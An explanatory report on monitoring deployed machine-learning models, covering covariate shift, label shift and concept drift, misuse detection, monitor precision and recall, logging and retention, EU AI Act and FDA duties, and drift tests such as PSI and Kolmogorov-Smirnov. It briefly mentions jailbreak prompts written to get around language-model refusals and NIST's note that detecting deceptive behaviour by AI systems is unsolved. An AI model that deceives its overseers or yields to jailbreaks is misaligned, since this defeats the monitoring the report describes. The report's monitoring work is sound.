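# Monitoring deployed machine learning for distribution shift and misuse

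## Changed data, changed use and misuse

A machine learning model learns patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, banks use them to spot fraudulent card payments, and the public asks questions of language models such as ChatGPT. Developers test a model before releasing it, but only on the data and users they can foresee. Monitoring a deployed model means checking whether it still works as it did in testing and whether people use it for purposes that its provider and the law allow.

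In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed monitoring practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) through three workshops and 87 papers. They separate "functionality", which covers whether a system continues to work as intended, from "security", which covers whether it withstands attacks and misuse. They also found that the field has hardly begun to settle its terminology. Two papers on changing data can use the same phrase to mean opposite things.

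### How data can change

Suppose a hospital trains a risk score on its own inpatients and then lends it to a clinic across town. For each patient, X stands for the inputs (age, blood tests, vital signs) and Y for the outcome the score predicts, such as whether the patient deteriorates within a day. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. The reference data is a sample that represents the conditions under which the hospital trained or validated the score, and the live data is what the score receives at the clinic. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions from which the two are drawn.

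A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and P(X|Y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track students' learning, distinguishes the usual kinds of shift by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The clinic's patients are older than the hospital's, but a 75-year-old with given blood results has the same risk at both. The score may still be less accurate at the clinic, because the hospital's data included few older patients or because older patients' outcomes are harder to predict anywhere.

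In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Deterioration is rarer at the clinic, but the patients who deteriorate look just like those who deteriorate at the hospital. This shift often causes harm. Suppose 10 percent of hospital patients deteriorate, and certain readings are nine times as common among them as among the rest. By Bayes' rule, a hospital patient with those readings has a 50 percent chance of deteriorating. If only 2 percent of the clinic's patients deteriorate, the same readings mean a chance of about 16 percent, and a model that still reports 50 percent will send nurses to many patients who don't need them.

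In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. For example, if the clinic's doctors start to intervene earlier, patients with the same readings as before will deteriorate less often. A monitor that compares only inputs cannot detect this change, however much data it collects, so someone has to look at outcomes.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes such a move, from intensive-care records at a Boston hospital to a second site. In the Boston data, about 4.4 percent of five-minute windows on the cardiac unit contain a deterioration event. The rate at the second site is unknown in advance, and the plan is to estimate it from the first 500 patient-days. The paper's example of covariate shift is a site whose patients have higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, which raises the predicted risk but not the true rate of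 events. Strictly, this can't be covariate shift alone, because if a given level of the marker carried the same risk at both sites, and the model had learned that risk correctly, more high readings would mean more events.

Real shifts tend to mix in this way, though researchers were slow to accept this. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, thought that cases where both factors change at once were rarer than the pure kinds and impossible to solve. In medicine, at least, mixed shifts seem to be more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that a flu season changes how many people are ill, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change what the illness looks like. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*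 drops the requirement that P(Y|X) stay fixed under covariate shift, since a single unmeasured factor can affect both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. The pure kinds are still worth distinguishing because each suggests a different repair. For label shift, the clinic might only need to recalibrate the score, whereas for concept drift it would probably need to relearn the relation between inputs and outcome.

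Moreno-Torres and colleagues add a causal condition that helps in guessing which factor will stay the same. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift (their "prior probability shift") for problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. A hospital risk score can involve both kinds of input, since age contributes to deterioration, while a blood marker may reflect a disease already under way.

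The same survey found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a broad review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. From here on, this report uses the terms in the narrow senses given above.

### Different data, or a worse model

Changed data is a reason to ask whether the model has become worse. It doesn't answer the question, and Podkopaev and Ramdas make the separation exact. They compare the model's risk (its expected loss, which for a yes-or-no classifier can simply be the error rate) on reference data, R_S, with its risk on live data, R_T. A shift is harmful when

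R_T > R_S + ε

where ε is a tolerance that the operator sets in advance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a score that errs on 10 percent of the hospital's patients and 13 percent of the clinic's has met a benign shift, however different the patients.

One of their illustrations has two classes of points whose centres lie four standard deviations apart, and the share of the first class drops from 70 to 30 percent. A boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies about 2.3 percent of each class, so the error rate does not change. But a model that had learned the old shares would now overstate the probability of the first class for points near the boundary, just as the risk score did at 50 percent. Whether a shift counts as harmful therefore depends on which loss the operator monitors.

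Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a score that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector found no shift when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test (a blood test for heart damage) in 2015, even though the model uses laboratory results. It did detect a shift when the number of orders for two other blood tests changed at another hospital, and the score became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk. Models trained at academic hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but the reverse was not true.

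Moving a model to a new hospital usually lowers its accuracy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81 percent lost accuracy on outside data. But such a move is a large and deliberate change of setting. Operators also track everyday drift in individual input features, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the correlation between this drift and actual performance loss as weak. Conversely, concept drift can ruin a model while the inputs look exactly as before.

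### Permitted and prohibited use

Misuse here means using the model for an end that the provider's policy or the law prohibits. Neither the data nor the error rate is enough to determine whether it is happening. Both misuse and legitimate use can occur with or without a shift in the inputs. In the table, the hospital's licence for the risk score forbids both using it to ration care and copying it.

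| | Permitted use | Prohibited use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the reference data | Ward doctors score the kind of patients that the validation covered | An administrator scores those same patients to decide whom to send home early and save money |
| Inputs have shifted | The clinic scores older, sicker patients during a flu season | A competitor submits thousands of invented patients in order to copy the score |

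The administrator's use is hard to detect because the inputs don't include its purpose. The patients are real, their blood tests are ordinary, and the score is as accurate as ever. The same difficulty is easier to see with language models. *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, from CEE Legal Matters, describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone uses it at work to screen CVs anyway. A request to summarise a CV looks like ordinary office work, and a request to find the security hole in a piece of code may read the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker.

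A little algebra shows how far this goes. Let m be the share of inputs that come from prohibited use. Then live inputs follow the mixture

P(X) = (1 − m) P(X|permitted) + m P(X|prohibited)

If the two components are identical, P(X) does not depend on m, and comparing inputs with reference data cannot reveal the misuse. If the components differ completely but m is one in ten thousand, misuse changes the probability of any set of inputs by at most one in ten thousand. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the guide to a software library for testing data, notes that a batch can pass a drift test and still contain a few anomalies, because the rest of the batch dilutes them.

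Some misuse involves unusual input. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around a language model's refusals, as one form of out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike the model's training data. But unusual input is poor evidence of intent because it has so many innocent causes. Subasri and colleagues list causes of shift in health care that include staffing, instruments, epidemics, payment incentives and the make-up of the patient population. An operator who treated every drift alarm as a sign of abuse would spend most of the time investigating flu seasons and new laboratory equipment.

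Out-of-scope use falls between innocent shift and misuse. It means using a model for a population, task or setting for which nobody has validated it, whatever the user's intent. A nurse who runs an adult risk score on a 14-year-old is doing this, probably with good intentions. Whether the use appears as a shift depends on the inputs. If the score takes age as an input, a drift test may detect a run of teenagers. If the nurse instead uses the score on ordinary adult patients to decide who needs a hospice referral, only the task has changed and the inputs look normal. Out-of-scope use is also misuse if the policy prohibits it.

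The EU's AI Act draws these lines differently. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 3*). It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose which "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). The case of the nurse with the 14-year-old would fit this definition. A European compliance file may therefore record as misuse what this report calls out-of-scope use, without implying that the user meant harm.

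### Scoring a monitor

Any monitor that flags cases makes two kinds of error, and a single accuracy figure hides both. Suppose a provider has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are in truth misuse, and runs a monitor over all of them:

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 80 of 278, or about 29 percent. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". A monitor that flagged nothing would classify 99 percent of these conversations correctly but have a recall of zero.

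Recall and the false-positive rate each use one column of the table. Precision uses both, so it falls as true cases become rarer, even if the monitor has not changed. So does the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. In *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, a model's F1 fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at a general hospital. Abnormal films made up 48.4 percent of the training data and 27.9 percent of the hospital's test set. If recall and precision both started at 0.831, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the lower share of abnormal films would reduce F1 to about 0.74. On that assumption, label shift accounts for about half the drop. One possible explanation for the rest, given in the paper, is that many of the abnormal films the model missed showed rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared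 in only 0.46 percent of its training examples.

### Models with no narrow population

All of this requires clearly defined reference data. A hospital can say which wards, years and patients its score came from, but the provider of a general-purpose language model has more trouble defining such data. Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI*, a New Zealand government fact sheet on EU policy, describes such a model as one that people can use for a wide range of tasks and build into many other systems. Its developers trained it on a large part of the web, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) remarks that this blurs the boundary between what is inside the training distribution and what is outside it. A legal question in Portuguese, a broken spreadsheet formula and a request for a poem all resemble the training data to some degree.

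Researchers cannot be sure that text is new to a commercial language model, even if it contains typos. To obtain text that was certainly new to a model, *At the Edge of Understanding* trained one from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories expected to be free of typos, and then introduced typos into a controlled share of the words.

Even a broad language model is vulnerable to change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, notes that the task rule, prompt style, tool interface or safety policy can all change after training. A new policy behaves much like concept drift. If a provider tightens its rules, the same prompt that used to deserve a full answer may now deserve a refusal. Users also adapt their prompts to the model's answers, so the model's behaviour helps shape the traffic that a monitor would compare with past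 traffic.

A company that builds a narrow product on a general-purpose model has a reference population for its traffic. A bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions knows roughly what its customers ask, and can notice when they start asking for Python code. The model's provider, which serves many other customers too, can compare this month's traffic with last month's, but last month's traffic is no standard of what is safe or allowed. The provider has to compare use with a written policy that lists what it prohibits and with a record of what it has tested, which shows where it has grounds to trust the answers. A surge of medical questions in Swahili would break no rule, but it would deserve attention if the provider had tested medical answers only in English.

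## Recording intended use, reference data and live traffic

A monitor compares a model's live use with its expected use. Before deployment, the operator therefore has to write down what the model is for, choose reference data that represents normal conditions and decide what to log from each request. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair because the operator can't log past requests retroactively.

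### Statements of intended use

A statement of intended use helps a monitor most when it names a population, a task, a setting and the prohibited uses in terms that someone can check against records. "For appropriate patients, under clinical supervision" fails, since no hospital database has a field for appropriateness. Here are two invented statements, one for the hospital's risk score and one for the bank's mortgage chatbot:

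| | Hospital risk score | Mortgage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Inpatients aged 18 or over on the hospital's medical and surgical wards | Logged-in customers of the bank who write in English |
| Task | Estimate the probability of deterioration within 24 hours, so that nurses can decide how often to check a patient | Explain the bank's published mortgage products and the steps of an application |
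| Setting | Hourly scores from the electronic patient record, on the ward screen | The bank's own website and app, with one tool that looks up current interest rates |
| Prohibited uses | Choosing whom to discharge or refuse treatment; copying the model | Recommending a particular loan; approving or refusing credit; work unrelated to mortgages |

The hospital can use a simple query to check whether the score is being used only for its intended population, because every request includes the patient's age and ward. The query would find the 14-year-old from the earlier example the same day. To check whether staff are following the ban on using the score for discharge decisions, the hospital can record which account opened each score and on which screen. If bed managers keep opening scores shortly before patients go home, someone should ask them why, since there may be an innocent explanation.

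Checking the chatbot's statement takes more judgment. Logins and a language detector can be used to check the population, but a person or a program has to read messages and sort them by topic to check the task, and both make mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees a similar problem in medical devices built on generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports the agency's view that open-ended inputs, multiple subtasks and variable outputs can make a product's intended use harder to limit.

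Vendors also have legal reasons to word these statements carefully. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a customer who turns a general system into a "high-risk" one takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider normally has to help with documentation and technical access. "High-risk" is the Act's term for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. A provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Microsoft's ban on filtering job applications with Copilot, in the hypothetical case described earlier, might well exempt it in this way. Because a ban in the terms of use can serve this legal purpose, it is poor evidence that the vendor looks for violations.

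### Choosing the reference data

The reference data should match the stated intended use. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told a conference that developers must train AI algorithms on data that reflects the intended-use population and should validate them in that population, according to MedTech Dive. An operator still has to choose which sample to compare with live data, usually the training set, a held-out validation set (data the developers kept out of training) or an early stretch of live use.

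Suppose the risk score is wrong for 4 percent of the training patients and 10 percent of the validation patients. From the first day of live use, a software fault sends the model the results of one type of blood test in the wrong unit, and the live error rate is 18 percent. The operator's tolerance is five percentage points, as before.

| Reference data | Error rate on it | Alarm above | Result if live error is 10%, as in validation | Result if live error is 18%, with the fault |
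|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 4% | 9% | Alarm | Alarm |
| Validation set | 10% | 15% | No alarm | Alarm |
| First month of live use, with the fault | 18% | 23% | No alarm | No alarm |

Using the training set as the reference causes a false alarm because the model has fitted the patients in it, including their quirks, and will do worse on almost any new ones. Developers also often rebalance training data, for example by adding copies of rare cases, and label shift will then seem to have occurred even though the live data hasn't changed.

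A validation set avoids this, but it usually comes from the same records as the training set and shares their defects. If both contain laboratory results that arrived hours after the model would have computed its score, the validation error rate will be too low. If clerks recorded deterioration wrongly, both sets contain those errors, and the 10 percent was measured against wrong labels.

Early live data includes the real delays, gaps and users, so it is good for detecting later changes. However, any fault present at launch is treated as normal. If the wrong unit affected both February and March, a test that compares the two months will not detect the error. Likewise, if a competitor was already copying the score in the first month, the patients it invented are in the reference data.

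A sensible procedure is to compare the first weeks of live data with the validation set, investigate the differences, and only then adopt a clean stretch of live data as the reference. The operator should keep that reference fixed, or at least keep an old copy, because comparing each month only with the one before hides slow decline. If the error rate rises by one point a month, the monthly change never exceeds a five-point tolerance, but after a year the rate is 12 points higher.

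Sometimes the operator has to delete the patient records behind the reference data. The operator can still keep counts and histograms of each input, which are enough to test each input separately for shift. They aren't enough to detect a change in how inputs occur together, such as kidney problems becoming common among young patients while the overall age and kidney figures stay the same.

### What to log

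Each field in a log makes some later question answerable:

| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input, or an embedding of it | Comparing live data with reference data |
| Output and confidence | Noticing that scores are creeping up, or that a chatbot refuses more often |
| Version of the model and its settings | Separating a change in the world from a software update |
| Account and time | Linking requests from the same user |
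| Tool calls and their results | Finding out what a chatbot did, as well as what it wrote |
| Later outcome | Measuring the error rate |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text or image, so that similar items get similar numbers. Embeddings take little space and suit statistical tests, but an investigator can't read a suspicious request directly from its embedding. They still pose a privacy risk, because researchers have sometimes reconstructed text from its embedding. Embeddings from two versions of a model aren't comparable, so updating the model can look like a shift in the data.

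The version field should record more than the model's name. Mondaq lists the parts of a generative medical device that may change after release, including prompts, retrieval strategies (how the system looks up documents), guardrails and the user interface. An operator who logs only the model's name could mistake the effects of a rewritten prompt for a change in the patients.

Outcomes arrive separately and often late. The hospital has to match each score to what happened to the patient over the next day, and it should also record any treatment in between. Otherwise, when a high score leads to treatment and the patient recovers, the score looks like a false alarm. A chatbot may have no outcome to match. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners often lack reliable correct answers to check a model's output against.

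All these fields need a shared request number. A chatbot's conversation may be stored in one system, its tool calls in another and the account details in a third, and without that number nobody can put the sequence back together.

### Sampling and retention

Storing everything is costly, so many operators will want to store a sample. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, of which 100 are misuse, and keeps a random 1 percent. The sample will contain one case of misuse on average, with a 37 percent chance of containing none. If one account spreads a prohibited task over 20 conversations, the sample has less than a 2 percent chance of including at least two of them. The provider could instead keep every conversation from a random 1 percent of accounts, which would keep the 20 conversations together but leave the other 99 percent of accounts unseen.

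One compromise is to keep the small fields (time, account, version) for every request, and the full text only for a random sample and for requests that a monitor flags. The operator should label which records are random and which are flagged, because flagged records alone can't be used to find what the monitor missed, and an error rate computed from both groups together would be misleading.

How long to keep the log depends on how long it takes to find out what happened. The hospital learns within a day whether a patient deteriorated, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaulted. Investigators who identify an abusive account in June will want to see what it did in March. But under European data protection law, organisations may keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. Deleting names does not always prevent identification. Rao and colleagues cite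 a warning from work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help a third party identify its users.

Some business customers negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has replied. The provider can still run automatic checks while the model is answering, but if it later learns of a new kind of abuse, it has no old conversations to search. It also can't connect a request with an earlier one unless it kept some record of the earlier one. Providers that keep conversations can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by grouping conversations by topic and showing staff only the groups.

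### Who can see the traffic

Three companies may handle a single question to the bank's chatbot: the model's developer, the bank as application builder, and a cloud host that runs the model. Contracts vary, but a typical division looks like this:

| | Model developer, selling access directly | Application builder | Cloud host running the developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Yes, but only briefly under zero retention | Yes | They pass through its machines, though it may have promised not to read them |
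| Identity of the end user | Usually only the builder's account | Yes | Usually only the builder's account |
| What the user did with the answer | No | Sometimes | No |
| Similar requests to other builders' products | Yes | No | Only among its own customers |

If a bank buys the model through a cloud host, the developer may receive no prompts. It is then hard to notice a person who splits a forbidden task between two companies' chatbots, because each company has only half of the task, and whoever could connect the halves may have neither the text nor the user's name. If the bank downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, only the bank can monitor it.

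Developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors use and shares what it finds, according to a 2024 transparency index quoted by Rao and colleagues. Sharing is legally difficult because privacy promises to business customers may forbid it and activity logs can contain personal data. Employers also can't see how staff use AI services through personal accounts.

### Gaps that NIST recorded

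The same document, NIST AI 800-4, is the broadest account of what practitioners say they lack. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium respectively. These figures add up to 216, though the document also gives a total of over 250. At the largest workshop, about 84 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors. The organisers took notes instead of recording, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The literature review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the team followed citations and suggestions. The document is a good list of practitioners' complaints, but it can't be used to estimate how common each one is.

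The authors sort monitoring into six categories. Besides functionality and security, they are:

- operations, or whether service is steady across the system's infrastructure
- human factors, or whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts, or whether it promotes "human flourishing"

NIST's full report distinguishes gaps, which are neglected areas, from barriers, which are known obstacles. The distinction is loose, since *New Report*, NIST's web summary from March 2026, lists methods for detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems as a gap, whereas the full report lists such detection as a barrier.

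Difficulty detecting drift is a barrier. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and what effect quick interventions have on the drift they are trying to measure. Setting baselines is a gap, and participants wanted agreement on which deviations from a baseline would trigger a review. Fragmented logging is another barrier, and agents make it worse. One of the reviewed papers argues that communication delays between many agents on different machines make it impossible to record the state of all of them at one instant.

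Misuse gets surprisingly little space. The definition of the security category includes it, but the only barrier specific to that category concerns deception by AI systems. Misuse by people appears under compliance, as "minimal tracking of terms of service violations". Participants noted that others can retrain a released model to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for this. Another paper in the review found little public information about how developers respond when users break their policies.

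### Legal duties in the European Union

The AI Act requires logging and monitoring for high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendments didn't change the wording of the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26, but delayed those duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
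| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise | As for Article 12 |
| 26 | The deployer (the organisation using the system) monitors it according to the provider's instructions, reports risks and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months on similar terms | As for Article 12 |
| 72 | The provider runs a monitoring system that collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | 2 August 2026 on paper |

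artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* confirms the postponed dates for that article. Logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer follow the system's operation, according to the text in SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*. Only for remote biometric identification does Article 12 specify particular fields. Providers of other systems have to work out which ones serve these purposes. Nor is the six-month minimum generous: a hospital that kept logs no longer than that would delete one winter's records before the next winter began.

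Article 72 will probably have no practical effect until the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply, because it covers only high-risk systems. The article itself is in a different chapter from the others and isn't named in the postponement. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and the European Union has clarified that further units of the same type and model share this exemption. A private hospital could therefore install an unchanged risk-scoring system in 2029 without these logging duties. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Where medical device law already gives equal protection,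 the Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not those in Articles 26 and 72.

A new penalty could help with the divided view of traffic described above. The rules already required the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaching this duty can now lead to a fine, although the duty itself takes effect only on the postponed dates.

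A rule on misuse takes effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. The Act will then prohibit providers from offering systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the providers have reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light. The preamble lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard. The rule applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so an image generator could need misuse monitoring a year before the logging requirement applies to hiring tools.

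### The FDA's position

The FDA has mostly recommended monitoring AI-enabled devices instead of requiring it, although general device law obliges manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries. Its main text on the subject, draft guidance from January 2025, advises that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Tarver told the conference that her centre planned to finalise the guidance, and an FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of documents the agency will publish as resources permit. AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

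Guidance on planned updates is more developed. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, if the FDA authorises the plan, later changes that follow it need no new application as long as the device remains safe and effective. The final guidance of August 2025 is nonbinding, but Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, advises companies to include monitoring in the plan and carry it out exactly as written. A manufacturer that neglects promised monitoring may therefore need new applications for later changes.

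The agency is less settled on how to monitor. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that it has asked which performance measures, data sources and review methods work in clinical use. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative devices, with comments due by 19 October. The paper sets no policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model (the general-purpose model on which a device runs) as well as their own. That would be difficult for a manufacturer whose supplier changes the model without notice. Mondaq reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Patients would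 then depend on the logs to reveal faults that testing now has to find before a device is sold.

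## Testing whether incoming data has changed

A shift test compares a batch of live data with the reference data. It produces either a distance between the two or a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. An operator chooses which features to compare and how much live data to include, then decides whether the result justifies an investigation.

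### Features and windows

For the hospital's risk score, the obvious features to test are the model's output and its inputs, such as age and blood tests. Columns such as patient numbers and admission dates don't belong in a test, because they are new by design and their live values will always differ from reference values.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested for changes in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They left two identifier columns in the comparison, and a feature-by-feature test raised an alarm on every batch, including those they had not altered. They had also taken the first rows of each batch and of the reference table instead of sampling at random, so they can't yet say whether the identifiers or the sampling caused the false alarms. An operator can guard against both problems by dropping identifiers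 and sampling the batch and the reference table in the same way.

The window is the batch of live data being tested. A larger window can reveal smaller changes but takes longer to fill. A hospital that admits 40 patients a day needs five days to collect 200. A window should also cover complete daily or weekly cycles. One Trendyol batch triggered every test even though no one had deliberately changed the data, and the authors attributed this to daily traffic patterns. A hospital that compared weekend data with a reference period of whole weeks would probably detect a shift every weekend.

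The standard formulas for p-values assume independent inputs. The hospital scores each patient every hour, so 200 patients produce 4,800 scores a day, but those scores contain little more information than 200 would. Testing one score per patient avoids treating the other 4,600 as independent evidence.

Comparing new data with a fixed reference, as recommended earlier, shows whether conditions still match those of validation. An operator can also compare each window of data with the one just before it to find out when a sudden change began. Pullu and colleagues did this on artificial data streams with adjacent windows of 5,000 items.

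### One feature at a time

Suppose the hospital divides its reference patients into four age bins with 25 percent in each. In the live window the shares, from youngest to oldest, are 30, 28, 24 and 18 percent. The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit scores, is

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the reference share of bin i and pᵢ its live share. Every bin whose share has changed adds a positive amount. The four amounts are 0.009, 0.003, 0.0004 and 0.023, which add up to about 0.036. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the shortage of the oldest patients. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action.

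Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) that the PSI is infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the two samples being compared. Merging bins fixes this but can hide a change. Du Pisanie and Visagie give an example in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (2020), where ten bins that each held 10 percent come to hold 5 and 15 percent alternately. The PSI is 0.275, but merging neighbouring bins into five reduces it to zero.

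The chi-squared test uses the same shares together with the number of live inputs, n:

X² = n Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

For the age bins, the statistic is 0.0336n, or 336 for 10,000 patients and 6.7 for 200. With four bins, a statistic above about 7.8 has a p-value below 5 percent. The formula treats the reference shares as exact. If they came from a sample of only 200 patients, they would be noisy too, and the version of the test that allows for this gives a statistic of 3.6 for 200 live patients, with a p-value of about 0.31.

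The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. It uses the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of values at or below x, and finds the largest gap between the reference and live curves:

D = max |F_live(x) − F_ref(x)|

At the edges of the age bins, the cumulative shares are 25, 50 and 75 percent in the reference data and 30, 58 and 82 percent in the live data, so the largest gap there is 8 percentage points. For ungrouped values and a fixed reference, a gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds roughly 1.36/√n. KS works only for values with a natural order, so it can't be used on features such as ward name. According to DataEval, it is most sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution, and the related Anderson-Darling test is better at detecting changes in the extremes.

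| | 200 patients | 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Chi-squared statistic | 6.7 | 336 |
| p-value from chi-squared | about 0.08 | practically zero |
| KS gap | 8 points | 8 points |
| KS gap needed for significance | 9.6 points | 1.4 points |

The change in ages is acceptable by the customary PSI limit, yet the chi-squared test gives weak evidence of it with 200 patients and very strong evidence with 10,000. These results are consistent because PSI estimates the size of the change, while the p-value measures the strength of the evidence that there was any change. For the same change in ages, about 233 patients would be enough to bring the chi-squared p-value below 5 percent.

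With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. With 100,000 customers, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15 percent, but few bankers would rebuild a model because of such a small change.

An operator can therefore first decide how large a change matters, then test whether the data shows a change that large. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest an effect size that doesn't depend on n. It divides each bin's change by √(q(1 − q)) and averages the results, weighted by the reference shares. They treat values above 0.1 as important. The bank's increase in men scores 0.01, and the hospital's change in ages scores 0.092, just under the limit. They also propose measuring the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to explain to a manager. The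 hospital's age distributions overlap by 92 percent, so moving 8 percent of patients between bins would turn one into the other.

DataEval limits the sample size instead. One of its tests compares how well a neural network can reconstruct reference and live images. The test treats any batch of more than 75 images as if it had 75, and flags a shift in such a batch only if the average reconstruction error rises by at least about 0.2 standard deviations.

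### Where the PSI limits come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the limits for the population stability index (PSI) to a single page of a 1994 work by Lewis, who also coined the index's name. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 means the population is similar enough, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. He did not derive these limits from a tolerable change or from sampling error. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses a different limit and calls two distributions severely different at 0.2.

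If the population hasn't changed and the reference shares are exact, n × PSI, where n is the number of people sampled, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. With ten bins its average is 9, so PSI averages about 0.18 for 50 people and 0.0009 for 10,000. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 people from an unchanged population, using ten equal bins, PSI was at least 0.25 in 23.6 percent of samples. Du Pisanie and Visagie drew a million samples at each of several sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 people, and PSI never reached 0.1. When the population is stable, PSI tends to fall as sample size grows, contrary to Minitab's advice that it tends to rise.

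With ten bins, the PSI limit of 0.1 matches a 5 percent significance test on a sample of about 170. For a sample of 100,000 people, the same test would set the limit at 0.00017. Du Pisanie and Visagie conclude that PSI has little merit as a test or as an intuitive measure of difference. This seems too harsh for large samples, where a fixed limit at least prevents alarms over tiny changes.

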